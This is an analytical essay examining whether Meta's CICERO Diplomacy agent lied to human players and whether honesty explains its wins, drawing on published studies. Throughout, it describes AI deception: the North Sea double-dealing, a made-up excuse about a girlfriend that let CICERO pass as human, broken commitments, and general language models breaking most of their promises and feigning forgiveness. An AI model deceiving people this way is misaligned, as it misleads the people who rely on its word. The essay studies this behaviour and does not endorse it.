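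This makes one of Goff's claims hard to accept as he put it. He told Vice that the best human players learn that lies are a poor strategy and that "Cicero learnt that too". CICERO improved its strategy by playing against itself, but those practice games contained no conversation, so they could not teach it what happens after a lie. Goff may mean that test versions did better as the developers made them more truthful, in which case it was the developers who learned something about lying. A system that could foresee how losing trust would hurt its play might have lied as rarely as Goff advises. It might also have learned when a lie was safe, as DeepMind's contract-breaking program did near the end of its games.

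## Whether CICERO kept its word, and whether honesty won its games

Goff defends CICERO by saying it only "lied" by accident, when it changed its plan after sending a message. A colleague, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, also said it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Park and colleagues reviewed transcripts of its games for *AI Deception* and called it "an expert liar". Goff's explanation fits some of the exchanges they describe much better than it fits others.

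### The North Sea, the pact with Russia and the girlfriend

In the most serious case, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved in there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to invade and that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have changed its mind, because it made the offer to England after planning the attack.

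Their argument is strong but doesn't quite rule out a change of plan. CICERO could have planned the attack, switched to defending England and then switched back. The machine writing to England could also have been using an outdated plan. But CICERO would have had to reverse its plan twice, each time in a way that suited the player it was writing to. Even then, CICERO's last message told Germany about England's mistaken belief, which CICERO did nothing to correct.

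The dialogue model may also have failed to follow CICERO's plan. In the developers' trial of a check for such failures, the check let through 7 of the 20 contradictory messages and about 755 others, so about 0.9% of the messages that passed contradicted the plan. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, the *Science* paper on CICERO, that it sent an average of 128 messages per game. At that rate, roughly one message per game would have contradicted CICERO's own plan, though this estimate rests on only seven messages from an early version. If it is about right, CICERO misstated its plans several dozen times in its 40 league games without its planning module ever choosing to lie. Goff could fairly call those accidents, but they would have misled the recipients as much as deliberate lies.

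CICERO, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia and attacked anyway. This was a stab, but CICERO didn't necessarily lie to prepare it. When Russia asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to take the easy gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. That may be true, because CICERO did predict other players' moves. But it may just have written what people tend to write after stabbing someone, since its planning module didn't give the dialogue model reasons to report. Brown and colleagues list explaining the reasoning behind a set of moves among the dialogue model's weaknesses.

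A change of plan can't explain CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend. Its infrastructure went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this answer may have won trust by making CICERO seem human. CICERO was probably imitating the people in its training games, who chatted about their lives. Brown and colleagues knew that the model invented personal details, and they blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. Nobody planned this falsehood, but the researchers had kept CICERO's identity from the players partly to see whether it could pass as human.

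### Judging by the plan or by the listener

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A program can meet that definition without having any beliefs, so they don't have to establish what CICERO believed. But to show that CICERO produced false beliefs systematically, they would need some idea of how often it did so. CICERO sent about 5,000 messages in the league, and Park and colleagues describe a handful of exchanges without estimating how common such exchanges were.

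Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. A sender deceives a listener about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener accepts the false claim, and the sender does not act as though the claim were true. Suppose Germany accepts that France is peaceful and sends its armies east, while France prepares to take Munich. If France intentionally caused that move, it has deceived Germany, even if it wrote nothing false.

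By this standard, they class CICERO as deceptive because its opponents took it for a human and because its value-based filter could drop messages that would have revealed an attack. They accept that Meta's team was aiming for honesty. The filter fits the definition fairly well, because it screened messages by their expected effect on the recipient. But they make the filter sound more thorough than it was, since it usually didn't act and could still let a warning through.

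Adam Lerer, one of CICERO's lead researchers, has told a story about a player controlling Austria who praised CICERO while it was working toward Austria's defeat. The player had plainly formed a false belief, but CICERO could have produced it just by withholding its plans, so whether it lied depends on what it wrote.

Judging by effect makes sense if we want to know whether people can rely on a system. It is less useful for testing Goff's view of Diplomacy, because it groups a player who keeps quiet about an attack with one who promises peace. If we judge by the plan instead, Goff's defense works for the Russian pact, is strained for the North Sea, and fails for the girlfriend message, where CICERO had no sincere plan to change.

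### How often CICERO broke its word

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later measured how often CICERO kept its word. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of CICERO. The players knew that some opponents were bots, but not which ones. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. The researchers used a program to extract promised moves from the messages and check them against the moves that followed.

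| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than human players did, but it also wrote about twice as many messages. On average, each copy of CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4, which is nearly the same. The count per game matters more to an ally, because a broken promise that loses them Munich does the same damage however many accurate messages came with it.

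The detector was also unreliable. When experts checked a sample, they agreed with 20 of its 39 flags and found 8 messages it had missed. It could check only promises about particular moves, so it missed false offers of alliance and invented rumors.

These figures don't show that CICERO lied less than people did, because a broken commitment may have been sincere when it was made. The human players marked their own lies, but nobody could do the same for CICERO. The players marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, or about 5%, and 45 of their messages to each other, or 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to CICERO more because they believed it didn't hold grudges. Something like this follows from Goff's argument, since a player who won't retaliate gives others less reason to be honest.

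### The league result

In the 2022 league, CICERO played 40 games against 82 people and averaged 25.8% of the score. The seven shares in each game add up to 100%, so its six opponents averaged about 12.4% each. CICERO ranked 10th of the 83 participants overall and second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

CICERO scored very well, and it was at least designed to be truthful. But other advantages could explain its score. It was strong at tactics, and it kept up six conversations at once. Brown and colleagues found that the top 5% of players in their data sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. They therefore added rules that made CICERO write more often, such as one that made it try to contact every player at the start of each turn for the first two years of the game.

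To measure what CICERO gained by talking, the researchers compared its final orders in the league with the orders it would have given before any negotiation, as the supplement describes. They counted support moves, to or from CICERO, in which the supported unit made the move. Negotiation raised the count from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players managed 3.5, although their average score was less than half of CICERO's. Talking helped CICERO coordinate, but CICERO evidently didn't win by coordinating better than the human players did.

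### No test of honesty alone

Goff made a stronger claim to Vice, that "Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie". He had watched successive versions play, so his impression deserves some weight. But the developers changed other things as they built in truthfulness. Testing his claim would have required two versions with the same tactics and the same number of messages, one of them free to lie, and the supplement reports no such test.

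The nearest thing to a test of whether honesty helped CICERO win is the set of simulated games without intents or filters, but the bots in those games responded mainly to the number of messages. CICERO's average score against them fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it sent no messages, and rose to 50.4% when the researchers let it send about four times as many as usual.

The best support for Goff's view comes from a smaller check. A Diplomacy expert read messages from five games that CICERO played against itself, which the developers' software had blocked for contradicting CICERO's plan, and found none that would have helped it. This suggests that the filter didn't hurt CICERO's play. But the blocked messages were a language model's mistakes, and nobody had chosen them for what they might gain. CICERO never picked when and whom to deceive, as a skilled liar does, so we can't tell from its record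 whether that would have worked.

Goff's view that announcing its attacks did CICERO little harm is just as hard to check. Brown and colleagues set the value-based filter to apply when the best and worst candidate messages differed by as little as 0.7 percentage points of expected score. Many leaks may therefore have done CICERO little harm, as Goff says, but the team did not measure how much they hurt its results against people.

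A proper experiment would have required many games. The simulated scores came from 280 games and had a margin of about 1.7 points either way. If scores against people vary as much, 40 games would leave a margin of about 1.7 × √(280 ÷ 40), or 4.5 points. Comparing two versions of CICERO with 40 games each would probably detect only a large effect.

Markus Zijlstra, who also brought Diplomacy expertise to the project, differs from Goff in emphasis. He says that CICERO learned to exploit the communication phase. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, includes his account. Both men's accounts are testimony, and neither can replace the missing comparison.

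### Winning without being trusted

The 24 later games make it harder to credit CICERO's success to honesty. Copies of CICERO won 20 of them, but they also filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. CICERO still did better than humans with each of the seven powers. As Turkey, it finished with 6.9 supply centers on average, compared with 1.1 for humans, but the gap was tiny for Italy.

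CICERO did this even though people didn't trust it much. They suspected lies in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO and 7.1% of those from other humans. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. When CICERO suggested a move that a person hadn't been planning, it persuaded them 10.9% of the time, while humans persuaded each other 21.1% of the time.

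Goff's case for honesty depends on the honest player being believed, but CICERO won in these games even though people believed it less than they believed each other. Part of the distrust may have been prejudice against bots, which most players had learned to recognize by the end of a game. The 2022 league hid usernames and didn't disclose that an AI was playing, which would have protected CICERO from that prejudice, so trust may have mattered more there.

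Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much CICERO's messages contributed. They ran 180 games between seven copies of CICERO, in which three copies could send messages and the other four could not. In a third of the games, the three could write freely. In another third, only the content about moves got through, and in the rest, the researchers replaced the three copies' messages with random ones from old games. The better of the first two conditions gained 0.2 supply centers over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

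If CICERO does about as well with random messages as with its own, the honesty of its messages can't be why it wins. This is the main reason to doubt that CICERO's honesty explains its wins. But the test involved only bots, and copies of CICERO may be influenced much less by messages than people are. The researchers planned a version with human opponents in which CICERO could send only messages about moves. That would better test whether talking helps CICERO win, though it still wouldn't separate the effect of honest messages from that of dishonest ones.

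### Deception by general language models

CICERO was built for Diplomacy, but researchers have since tried general-purpose language models at the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave models a text description of the board and let them negotiate without special training. They report that models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support or attack. Some of this may have been incompetence, since the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

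In one experiment, they set up a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a particular method, and ran 20 trials of each method. Lying and sincere apology both worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. This counts against a general claim that lying fails, but the experiment lasted only one round of negotiation, so Turkey could benefit from a lie before anyone could catch it. The same small model, Mistral-Small, also played all six other powers, and it may be unusually easy to fool.

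Duffy and colleagues' results for whole games are more mixed. The two strongest models were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2. The other powers stayed friendly towards o3 even as its army grew, while Kimi-K2 was much less popular. Yet when the models could talk, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points on the study's scoring scale, too little to distinguish from chance. When they couldn't talk, it led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, being a reliable partner limited o3's gains, which is close to what Kostick would expect.

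*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a different conquest game, also with private negotiations and no rule against lying. In its example match, the winner hid a conflicting aim from one ally and talked that ally into attacking another. After the first ally betrayed it, the winner pretended to forgive, rebuilt the alliance and broke it on the final turn. The winner needed its ally's trust until the end and got it through deception, though one selected match can't show how often deception helps a player win.
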